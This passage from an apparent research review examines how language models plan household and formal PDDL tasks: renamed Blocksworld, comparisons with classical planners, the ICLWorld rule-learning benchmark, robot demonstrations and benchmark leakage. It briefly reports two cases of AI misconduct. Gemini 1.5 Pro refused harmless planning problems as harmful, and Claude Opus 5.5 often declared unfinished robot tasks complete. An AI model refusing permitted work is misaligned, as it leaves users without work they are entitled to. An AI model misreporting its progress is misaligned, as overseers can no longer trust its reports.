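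The full TESS system completed 85.1% of the tasks in the main part of Xu and colleagues' VirtualHome test, compared with 55.2% for ReAct using the same family of models. A version that wrote the whole plan at once completed 75.5%, even though it received a description of the entire apartment. On tasks that tended to involve more objects, TESS completed 71.4%, ReAct 21.7% and the whole-plan version 46.0%. On new types of task, TESS was barely ahead of the whole-plan version, at 74.7% to 73.4%.

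In ALFWorld, TESS, a system without training, completed 96.4% of tasks in familiar rooms and 98.5% in unfamiliar ones, compared with 82.8% and 80.6% for ReAct. But Chen and Chen's script solved every task in the unfamiliar rooms without a language model, and TESS was allowed 100 steps per task, twice as many as the script. TESS's ALFWorld scores are therefore better evidence that search helps than that household knowledge does.

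A test with camera images supports this reading. On EB-ALFRED's "Common Sense" tasks, GPT-4o completed 54% when it chose actions itself and 66% as part of TESS, although it had the same knowledge both times. On tasks that identify an object by its position, TESS did worse than GPT-4o alone, 42% against 52%, because it works out the goal mainly from the instruction rather than the image.

### A house that isn't as expected

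In these systems, the search can correct a bad guess. *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics* (Borro, Riddle and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens without that correction. It tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 50 times on each of ten tasks in a simulated home based on VirtualHome.

The model first writes a plan, which Borro and colleagues call a guide. Then, at every step, it receives the guide and a list of all the actions possible at that moment, and picks one. This is a very simple search, since the agent can't go back and try another path. The model doesn't have to check preconditions, because the list contains only possible actions, or decide when to stop, because the simulator ends the run as soon as the task is complete.

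The guide alone succeeded in 29% of runs, choosing actions without a guide succeeded in 41%, and combining the two succeeded in 69%. Some tasks needed both, such as making toast, where the guide alone never worked, choosing without it worked 2% of the time, and the combination always worked. The same model wrote the guide and chose the actions, so the improvement came from using its knowledge in two ways. Borro and colleagues didn't test a random chooser, which would have shown how much the list of possible actions contributes by itself.

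They then altered the household for four of the tasks, so that the television was already on and the bin, fridge and microwave were already open. These changes should not have made the tasks harder. When the model had no information about the state of the house, its guides had succeeded in 70% of runs for watching television, 78% for putting salmon in the fridge and 44% for microwaving it. In the altered house, all three rates fell to zero. The rate for the fourth task, throwing away an apple, was already zero before the change.

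The probable reason is that the guides included instructions to switch on the television or open the fridge, and the simulator rejects an action that has already been done. The prompt did not indicate that the fridge was closed, so that assumption came from the model. This is good evidence that the model's assumptions about houses shape its plans.

In another version, the prompt listed the state of every object, so the changes were visible to the model. The table gives success rates for that version.

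| Task | Guide alone, ordinary house | Guide alone, altered house | Guide and search, ordinary house | Guide and search, altered house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch television | 100% | 0% | 100% | 62% |
| Throw away the apple | 0% | 0% | 2% | 54% |
| Put salmon in the fridge | 38% | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Microwave the salmon | 8% | 0% | 98% | 90% |

The guides alone never solved three of the four tasks in the altered house, even though the prompt included the changes. For the apple and microwave tasks, this is only weak evidence that the model's prior misled it, because those guides almost never worked in the ordinary house either. The television task gives clearer evidence, since its guides went from always working to never working although the prompt listed the television as on. The model may have missed that entry among the house's roughly 450 objects, but it then relied on its prior.

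Most of these tasks no longer failed when the agent chose from a list of possible actions, since the list would not include opening a fridge that is already open. But success at watching television fell to 62%.

### Dropping the apple

The apple task failed in the ordinary house because the model chose the wrong word for the last action. It usually had the agent pick up the apple, open the bin and then use DROP. A person can throw an apple away by dropping it into an open bin, but in this simulator DROP only releases the object from the agent's hand. The apple counts as inside the bin only after a different action, PUTIN.

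When Borro and colleagues removed DROP, success rose from 2% to 68% without a guide and to 100% with one. The change gave the model no new facts about apples or bins, so it must already have had the right goal. The ordinary meaning of "drop" had misled it. Telling it to put the apple in the bin also helped, but less, raising success to 40% without a guide and to 88% or 100% with one, depending on the kind of guide.

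The agent failed at brushing teeth for a different reason. The toothpaste was closed, and the agent needed one hand to hold the tube and an empty hand to open it. The model usually picked up the toothbrush as well, which wouldn't stop a person from opening the tube, and success was between 10% and 12%. A hint about keeping a hand free raised this to between 28% and 66%. When the toothpaste was already open, the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time. The model had knowledge of how people brush their teeth, and its main difficulty was planning around a restriction that people don't face.

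## Planning problems with meaningless names

In Borro and colleagues' simulated home, the ordinary meaning of "drop" kept GPT-4o-mini from throwing away an apple. More often the meaning of a name helps, since a model can guess much of what a command called "open" does. Researchers in formal planning measure how much names help by giving a model the complete rules of a problem and replacing the names with meaningless ones.

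### How the test works

Researchers usually write formal planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL problem lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, the goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions as well as effects, the facts it makes true or false.

In Blocksworld, a standard example, an agent rearranges stacks of blocks and can hold only one block at a time. The table shows the action for picking up a block x from the tabletop, written with three sets of names. The second set comes from *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), and the random strings are invented.

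| | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | pick-up x | attack x | k7w x |
| Preconditions | clear x, on-table x, handempty | province x, planet x, harmony | r2p x, m9d x, t4c |
| Becomes true | holding x | pain x | z8h x |
| Becomes false | clear x, on-table x, handempty | province x, planet x, harmony | r2p x, m9d x, t4c |

The rules are the same in all three columns. Let γ(s, a) be the state that results from action a in state s, let r be the replacement of names, and let γ′ be the renamed rules. As long as r never gives two things the same name,

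r(γ(s, a)) = γ′(r(s), r(a))

Because this holds at every step, a plan reaches the goal exactly when the renamed plan reaches the renamed goal. To put block A on block B, the agent picks up A and stacks it on B. With the misleading names, the agent "attacks" A and then "overcomes" B with A. A classical planner solves both versions equally well because it searches through the rules without using word meanings.

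LID's shuffled vocabulary in VirtualHome also hid the meanings of words. GPT-2 had to learn the rules from demonstrations there, whereas the prompt states them in these planning problems.

### Early models on Mystery Blocksworld

Drew McDermott used disguised problems at the 1998 International Planning Competition to check that the planners weren't tailored to particular domains. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested language models the same way, with 600 Blocksworld problems of three to five blocks and a renamed version called Mystery Blocksworld. Both are part of *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark from the same group.

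Given the rules in plain English and no worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 ordinary problems, one problem with misleading names, and none with random strings. Adding one worked example left the ordinary score almost unchanged at 206, but raised the score to 26 with misleading names and 12 with random strings. When the example also explained the state of the blocks before and after each action, GPT-4 solved 54 problems with misleading names. Worked examples therefore compensated slightly for the loss of meaningful names, but GPT-4 still failed on more than 90% of the renamed problems.

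Even GPT-4's wrong plans helped a classical planner when the names were familiar. Valmeekam and colleagues passed GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planner that repairs faulty plans. LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plans for ordinary Blocksworld, compared with 15.8 when it started from nothing. With misleading names, GPT-4's plans gave no advantage (16.1 steps against 15.8).

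People did much better on the ordinary problems, where 39 of 50 participants produced a valid plan. They didn't attempt the renamed ones, which might be much harder for people too.

Larger models didn't solve the problem. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) report that, without an example, Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems and 0.8% of the Mystery ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery problems as harmful, perhaps because of words like "attack". Fine-tuning didn't help either. The fine-tuned planner in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* produced no valid plans with the new names and tended to write the original Blocksworld actions instead. Some fine-tuned ALFWorld agents had a milder form of this problem when their commands changed.

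The first large improvement came with o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names, and 37.3% of those with newly generated random strings as names. A worked example, which GPT-4 had needed, lowered o1-preview's score with misleading names to 41.6%.

Planning scores can also fall gradually as more names are replaced. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced a growing share of the names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. Qwen 2.5-72B, a model without special reasoning training, solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40.0% with all of them replaced. The last figure is far above what GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, which also lacked such training, scored on Mystery Blocksworld, probably because the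 40 problems were easier. Debnath and colleagues kept only problems that a simple search could solve within a fixed limit, and half of the problems it solved needed four steps or fewer. With only 40 problems, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 52.0–79.9% for the original names and 26.3–55.4% for the fully renamed version.

### Frontier models against classical planners

The most demanding comparison is by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The domains include stacking blocks (Blocksworld), running a lift, pushing boxes and delivering packages. Some Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks, whereas PlanBench's have at most five.

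Each language model received the rules and the task in PDDL, two solved tasks from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and couldn't use tools such as a programming environment. A program called VAL checked the plan against the rules, so a plausible plan with one impossible step counted as a failure. The three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory for each task. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had won tracks of the 2023 competition, and LAMA is a common baseline.

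| Planner | Ordinary names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | none |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 | none |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | none |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the classical planners when the names were ordinary, and came within three tasks of the best planner when they were random. This is strong evidence that a language model can plan from stated rules when the names are meaningless. Childsnack, the domain closest to housework, involves making sandwiches and serving them to children with allergies. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of its 45 tasks with ordinary names and 40 with random ones, while the best classical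 planner solved 31.

Random names don't remove everything the model has learned about a domain. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, from the structure of the rules. It also recognised Blocksworld, Floortile and Transport, but never the other four domains. Recognition explains little of the high score, though. With random names, the score fell by 7 tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. It should have fallen much more in the unrecognised domains if Gemini had relied on recognising them.

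Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning for the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Familiar names seem to reduce the amount of reasoning the model needs, even when it can solve the tasks without them. But some of the extra reasoning may come from having to copy awkward strings correctly, which doesn't depend on commonsense knowledge.

Removing meaningful names has a less consistent effect when the model writes a program instead of a plan. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had models write Python programs to solve any task in a domain. When symbols replaced names, so that "(at dog kitchen)" became "(p2 o1 o3)", programs that chose actions directly did better in one of ten domains and worse in two. Programs that scored states to guide a search did better in three and worse in two. The models wrote several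 programs for each domain, and the researchers kept the one that did best on small training problems. This selection may have hidden many failures, but the results still show that a model can write a working program without meaningful names.

### Reasoning training and stored knowledge

GPT-5 solved 205 ordinary tasks, while GPT-4.1 solved 20. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains the difference, but the two models differ in many other ways, including what they learned in pretraining.

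*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo et al., 2026) compares two more closely matched models. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has ordinary instruction tuning, are both built on Qwen2.5-32B, so they share the same size and pretraining. The table gives their success rates on 300 four-block problems.

| Model | Misleading names | Ordinary names |
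|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0% | 38% |
| QwQ-32B | 35% | 96% |

Reasoning training is associated with a gain of 58 points with ordinary names and 35 points with misleading ones. Both models started with the same store of facts from pretraining, so neither gain can come from a larger one. QwQ still scored 61 points higher with ordinary names than with misleading ones, compared with 38 points higher for the other model. As in the invented table in the first section, part of the success (96 − 38 − 35 + 0 = 23 points) appears only when reasoning training and ordinary names are both present.

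The type of reasoning training also matters. Another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, solved 81% of the ordinary problems but only 8% of those with misleading names.

To find out what QwQ does with the extra reasoning, Kharlapenko and colleagues examined the vectors that represent each action inside the network. As QwQ reasoned, the vector for a word like "attack" came to resemble the vectors for other words that stood for picking up a block. Inserting these later vectors early in the reasoning raised accuracy by up to ten points for some sets of names, which is good evidence that the changes help QwQ plan.

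QwQ's base model showed similar changes when it read QwQ's reasoning, so the ability to give a word a new meaning seems to come from pretraining. This would be a benefit of pretraining that requires no knowledge of households. Reasoning training seems to get the model to write enough to use the ability. QwQ averaged about 16,000 tokens on each problem with misleading names, compared with about 1,500 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

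### Names that mislead

Misleading names remove information, and they may also lead the model to plan according to what the words usually mean. QwQ's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% across 15 sets of names for the same problems. It did worst when the new names formed a coherent story, such as gardening or a court case, and better when they had little to do with one another. Adding random noise to the vectors in the network's early layers raised its accuracy, probably by weakening the words' usual meanings. Some of the model's everyday knowledge therefore made it worse at these problems.

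Random strings had the opposite problem, as QwQ recognised one such version as Blocksworld and solved it with about 2,000 tokens of reasoning. This suggests that its training data included something similar. Models can draw on outside knowledge even in ordinary Blocksworld. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), a Gemini model treated an unordered list of facts as towers of blocks. The researchers suspected that the model was using its knowledge of Blocksworld, so they reworded the problem.

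Deliberately bad names have a larger effect. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) tested two reasoning models from 2025 on Blocksworld and two simple tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds. They compared the original names with random English words, names meant to deceive, and deceptive names optimised to make a model fail. The table gives success rates when the model had to write the whole plan in one attempt.

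| Model and task | Original | Random words | Deceptive | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, go to an object | 97% | 94% | 57% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1, unlock a door | 83% | 73% | 63% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Blocksworld | 89% | 56% | 55% | 33% |
| o4-mini, go to an object | 100% | 94% | 77% | 60% |
| o4-mini, unlock a door | 93% | 57% | 70% | 16% |
| o4-mini, Blocksworld | 92% | 44% | 72% | 40% |

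Random words hardly affected success on the easiest task but roughly halved o4-mini's success on Blocksworld. The optimised names reduced success the most in every case. They are a worst case, because the researchers selected them for causing failures, and nobody would name a real household robot's commands this way.

Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what each optimised name stood for. In the task of going to an object, it recovered most of the original meanings, and it planned well once they rewrote the task using its translations. The model could therefore interpret the rules but often failed to do so while planning. SaliTrap similarly found that models did not always use facts they could state.

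Feedback closed part of this gap. When DeepSeek-R1 could revise its plan after a checker pointed out errors, its success on Blocksworld with optimised names rose from 33% to 76%. On the door task it rose only from 14% to 27%. A household agent also gets feedback when the simulator rejects a command, so it may recover from some misunderstandings that would make a plan written in one attempt fail.

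### Household agents without the rules

Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) divide planning into two parts: knowing which actions exist, what they require and what they change, and putting those actions in an order that reaches the goal. They argue that language models' broad knowledge helps mainly with the first part. In the formal tests, the PDDL file already provides the information about actions, along with the position of every object.

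Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks with meaningless names, so a strong recent model can plan from stated rules with little help from word meaning. Commonsense knowledge is therefore not necessary for planning when the prompt gives all the rules.

Household agents usually aren't told the preconditions of their actions. GPT-3 received only a task name such as "Brush teeth" in VirtualHome, and LLM-Planner's prompt listed eight actions without their preconditions. If someone replaced "egg", "heat" and "microwave" with random strings in such a prompt, the model couldn't infer that the microwave has a door, because only the familiar words connect the task to what it has learned about kitchens. The formal results therefore don't show that commonsense plays no role in household planning.

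Giving a household system correct rules can improve its performance only modestly. In TESS the gain was about ten points, because the model's own rules were already mostly right.

Older models give better evidence that household planning draws on something other than a general ability to plan. The GPT-3 version text-davinci-002 solved only 41 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems (6.8%), even when given the complete rules and a worked example. The same model completed 78.4% of ALFWorld tasks with ReAct, a score it can't have reached by working out long plans from rules. Household knowledge could explain the difference, but so could the two examples of the same type of task that ReAct provides. Household tasks also require less planning, as Valmeekam and colleagues point out, because their steps interfere with one another less than Blocksworld moves do.

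Giving an agent access to the rules may not be enough either. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on formal problems described in ordinary English. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks when the model wrote a complete plan. When agents acted one step at a time and a single impossible action ended the attempt, none solved more than 40%. These agents could look up the rules and the current state at any time, but they mostly acted without checking the state.

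A direct test would use the same household tasks in four versions, varying whether the prompt includes the rules and whether the names are meaningful. If commonsense knowledge mainly supplies missing rules, meaningful names should help a great deal when the prompt omits the rules and very little when it includes them. None of these studies ran all four versions.

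## Arbitrary rules taught in the prompt

Unlike the formal planning tests, which changed the names of things but kept the rules, *ICLWorld* (November 2026) keeps ordinary names and adds rules that an agent can't infer from common sense, such as loading coloured blocks into a box in a particular order. The agent has to learn these rules from its prompt or guess them. The benchmark therefore tests task learning, in Pan and colleagues' sense, in models from late 2026.

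### Three rules for the same goal

*ICLWorld* has 160 tasks. In 110 of them the agent uses a computer, and in the other 50 it controls a simulated two-armed robot at a table. Each task has one goal and three alternative rules, which require different behaviour in the same starting situation.

| Goal | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set two drawers open or closed | Open only the upper red one | Open only the lower blue one | Open both |
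| Load four blocks into a box | Red, yellow, blue, green | Red, green, blue, yellow | Green, blue, yellow, red |
| Rewrite messages to customers | Small first letter, then capitals | Capital first letter, then small letters | Capitalise every word |

An agent that follows its own habit instead of the rule can satisfy at most one of the three, so success under all three is good evidence that it followed the prompt.

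The agent receives the rule as a written description, as a video of someone applying it without stating it, or not at all. In the videos for the robot tasks, a person moves real objects by hand, and the agent has to apply the same rule in the simulator.

To prevent leakage, the developers built all 30 environments and recorded all 630 videos themselves. Half of the environments are altered copies of the other half. For example, a copied web application has a different layout, and the copied robot simulator has a different arm and table.

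### Success with and without the rule

Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 82% of computer runs but only 27% of robot runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 76% and 26%. The other four models succeeded on 19–32% of computer runs and at most 8% of robot runs.

The developers also tested three of the models without the rule, on 37 computer tasks and 17 robot tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Computer: no rule | Computer: text | Computer: video | Robot: no rule | Robot: text | Robot: video |
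|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.4 | 67.6 | 75.7 | 0 | 11.8 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.7 | 24.3 | 8.1 | 0 | 17.6 | 5.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.1 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 |

The three models had six successes without the rule, all on computer tasks. Three of these came from a task about merging conflicting records, where each model kept the newer value of each field, which happened to be the rule. GPT-6 Astra's gain of more than 60 points on computer tasks is strong evidence that it learned from the prompt. The robot results are much weaker evidence, because GPT-6 Astra completed only two or three of the 17 tasks even with the rule.

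The low scores without the rule don't measure how much prior knowledge contributes to ordinary chores, because *ICLWorld* deliberately uses rules that nobody could infer from the goal. In most kitchens the usual way to heat an egg is also the right way, so a model that relies on its expectations will often succeed. Even in *ICLWorld*, applying a rule requires prior knowledge, such as what a capital letter is and how to save a file.

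Some of the success with videos came from copying, so a video of nearly the same task can make a weak model look as if it has learned the rule. On 13 easy computer tasks, the four weaker models succeeded 84.6% of the time when the test repeated the situation in the video, but only 46.2% of the time when the developers replaced the items and kept the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra fell only from 100% to an average of about 88%. When the models were given written rules, replacing the items hardly changed average success across all six.

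### Rules that fit the model's expectations

With video demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra solved 18 of the 37 computer tasks (48.6%) under rule A, 18 (48.6%) under rule B and 28 (75.7%) under rule C. It solved 14 tasks (37.8%) under all three rules. The most it could have solved under all three was 18, because it solved only 18 under rule A.

The developers suggest that success depends partly on how well a rule agrees with the model's priors. In 2048, a puzzle game in which the player merges numbered tiles, models did far better with rules to maximise the score or the merged tiles than with a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner. When models labelled the difficulty of programming problems, they followed rules based on the number of examples on the screen more often than a rule based on whether the problem's ID was odd or even.

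These two cases are only suggestive. Keeping the largest tile in a corner is common advice for human players, so this rule may not contradict what a model learned about 2048 in pretraining. The developers also didn't rate the rules for naturalness before testing, which would have let them measure its effect. Rule C was the easiest version for GPT-6 Astra on the computer tasks but the hardest for the other two models, so how well a rule fits what a model has learned may differ between models.

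Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, measured the effect of expectations more directly by pairing ordinary tasks with versions that had altered rules. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, although the method of adding and carrying is the same. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) writes the comparison as

h(f, w_default, x) against h(f, w_cf, x)

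Here h is the model, f is the task, x is the input and w is the set of assumptions about the world, either the usual set or a counterfactual one. A model that had learned a general method should do about equally well under both.

The eleven tasks included spatial reasoning with rotated directions. GPT-4 and the other 2023 models did much worse under the altered rules, though usually better than chance. The researchers also asked separate questions to check whether a model had understood the new rule. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly, so misunderstanding the rules can't explain most of its decline.

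The scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *ICLWorld* show that the best models can now follow many arbitrary rules. They don't show whether the gap found in 2023 has closed, because *ICLWorld* doesn't include ordinary versions of its tasks for comparison. Earlier results on overriding expectations are mixed. Large models learned flipped labels from examples, but GPT-4o-mini kept misusing DROP in a simulated home until Borro and colleagues removed the action.

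A household version of the 2023 test could use one kitchen where the microwave heats food and another where a cupboard does, with each prompt stating the rule for its kitchen. If a model did equally well in both kitchens, its prior knowledge of microwaves would add little once the prompt contained the rule.

### Robot failures after the model knows the rule

Before each run, the developers asked the agent a multiple-choice question about the rule. GPT-6 Astra answered 98.0% of the robot questions correctly but completed 19.6% of the corresponding tasks. For computer tasks, it answered 97.3% of the questions correctly and completed 57.7% of the tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash answered every robot question correctly and completed 5.9% of the robot tasks. Misunderstanding the rule is therefore unlikely to have caused most of these failures, although choosing the rule from a list is easier than working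 it out unaided.

In one run, GPT-6 Astra had to load blocks into a box in a set order. It identified the order and started with the right block, but the block didn't settle into its place. The model tried several times to grip it again, then gave up. GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs. Claude Opus 5.5 more often declared the task finished when it wasn't, in 56% of its failed runs.

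*RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in 22 other simulated tasks. Only 2–6% of the subtasks that agents attempted failed because the agent misunderstood the scene. The other failures came from a poor way of handling the object or imprecise movement.

*ICLWorld*'s robot scores therefore depend on both planning and manipulation. Without a test that uses a perfect controller, like Song and colleagues', a score of 26% is weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra plans badly.

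### Do demonstrations help robot agents?

Studies from autumn 2026 disagree about whether demonstrations help GPT-6 Astra control a robot. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, found that a single demonstration lowered the model's success rate on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control*, found the opposite on RoboDojo and another simulated benchmark, RoboTwin. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboICL*, and Sharma and colleagues also found large gains from demonstrations.

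| Study | Tasks | Measure | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 34 from RoboDojo | Success | 22.9% | 17.9% with images, 12.9% as text |
| Guo and colleagues | 34 from RoboDojo | Success | 34.0% | 43.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | 50 from RoboTwin | Success | 53.2% | 73.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | 3 with a real robot | Partial credit | 14.5% | 63.3% |
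| Sharma and colleagues | 5 from RoboARCade | Partial credit | 53.5% | 73.0% |

Chance may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues ran each of 340 scenes once under each condition. When demonstrations with images were added, 31 scenes went from failure to success and 48 went from success to failure. If the demonstrations made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. With text demonstrations, 18 scenes improved and 52 got worse, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

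The form of the demonstration probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues' image demonstrations recorded the gripper's exact positions in a different arrangement of the objects, and the researchers suggest that the model may have reused positions that didn't suit the new scene. Guo and colleagues converted each demonstration into simple relative commands, such as moving the left arm a certain distance along one axis, and added a short reason for each step. They also showed the model what every basic command did. This resembles ALFWorld, where some of the benefit of worked examples came from learning the commands.

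Changing the system around the model had a large effect even without demonstrations. Across all 42 RoboDojo tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' system and 35.7% in Guo and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues' prompt already described each task and how the benchmark scored its stages, so a demonstration may have added little information about what to do.

The averages also combine very different results across tasks. In a separate simulated test of ten tasks, Liu and colleagues found that one demonstration raised average partial credit from 45.6% to 60.6%. Scores rose from 16% to 100% for building a tower and from 4% to 84% for folding clothes. These two gains account for more than the whole improvement, because scores on the other eight tasks fell slightly on average. The score for sorting objects fell from 100% to 71%.

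Their real robot improved further with three demonstrations, to 78.9%, though it sometimes followed them too closely. It folded the demonstrated towel perfectly but scored only 40% on a larger one. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra study training demonstrations and write its own notes and helper programs. This raised its success from 70.8% to 90.8% on four humanoid tasks, but here too the benefit shrank when the test tasks differed more from the demonstrations.

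A demonstration can come from a person instead of a robot. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, showed GPT-6 Astra a video of a person picking up a towel or a notebook. On each task, its successes with a real robot rose from zero to two out of three attempts, though three attempts are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

These gains are weak evidence about household commonsense, because the demonstrations mainly helped with how to move. Sharma and colleagues' agent used its own earlier success to decide which block to pick up first and how to turn the gripper. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra chose the correct mahjong tile but failed all 50 attempts at the task. A planner that writes only subgoals would not have faced this difficulty with movement.

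### Benchmark solutions in the training data

*ICLWorld* could rule out leakage because it used only original material. By contrast, solutions to ALFRED, ALFWorld and VirtualHome are public in forms that a language model can easily learn from.

- **ALFRED.** According to *Learning to Reason over Scene Graphs* (2023), every sample includes a formal high-level plan and an English description of the goal and each step.
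- **ALFWorld.** *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) uses 1,655 ALFWorld transcripts from AgentTraj-L, a released collection of successful agent runs. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (2025) lists several other collections for training agents that cover simulated physical tasks.
- **VirtualHome.** *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (2023) describes a list of 5,088 example programs for 202 activities. Some activities had exactly the same solution as others, and removing these duplicates left 183. A model could therefore have seen the solution to a test activity under another name.

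At least one model was certainly trained on this kind of material. *ReAct Meets ActRe* (2024) reports that developers fine-tuned AgentLM-70B on transcripts from all 3,553 ALFWorld training tasks. For the closed models in most planning papers, the public evidence shows only that leakage was possible.

Leakage can occur even if a model never saw the test solutions. Chen and Chen's ALFWorld script needed only a template for each type of task and the usual locations of objects in the training games. A language model trained on enough transcripts of those games could have learned both. It would then search the fridge for an egg and heat it before putting it down, just as a model with general knowledge of kitchens would. One worked example in the prompt could be enough for it to recognize the benchmark, so its behavior would look like commonsense combined with few-shot learning.

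Leakage can't explain the earliest results in ALFRED and ALFWorld. Jansen's planner and Micheli and Fleuret's agent both used GPT-2, which OpenAI trained before ALFRED's release in December 2019, so they could not have learned the benchmark's solutions in pretraining. Leakage is harder to rule out for later results. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) avoided the strongest models when collecting ALFWorld runs because they succeeded too often to provide enough failures. High scores alone can't show whether these models use general knowledge of kitchens or knowledge of ALFWorld itself.

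Leakage is hard to detect even with access to the training text. Brown and colleagues checked GPT-3 for leakage by searching for runs of 13 identical words. *WinoWhat* (2025) explains that this method can miss rephrased material, so it could easily miss an ALFRED plan rewritten in another notation.

A more controlled method is to deliberately add test questions to the training text. *Hubble* (2025) did this with several tests, including PIQA and HellaSwag. On a language test called MUNCH, models did better on questions that had appeared more than 16 times in training, although models trained without the added questions already scored very high. None of the studies covered here did this with household plans, so it isn't known how many copies of an ALFRED solution would noticeably raise a planner's score.

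Altering a benchmark doesn't settle the question either. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that uneven scores on altered versions don't confirm leakage. In household planning, changing the facts also makes genuine commonsense misleading. The table shows the results expected from a model that relied entirely on one source of knowledge.

| Test | General household knowledge | Memorised benchmark solutions |
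|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | Success | Success |
| New home and new tasks, usual facts | Success | Mostly failure |
| Original benchmark with eggs in the bathroom, not mentioned in the prompt | Slow search or failure | Slow search or failure |
| Arbitrary rule, not mentioned in the prompt | Failure | Failure |

Only the second test separates leakage from household commonsense. *ICLWorld* comes closest to the fourth test, so it excludes both. To separate them, researchers would need to test ordinary chores in a private, newly built home with its own layout and commands, but with objects in their usual places, such as eggs in the fridge.
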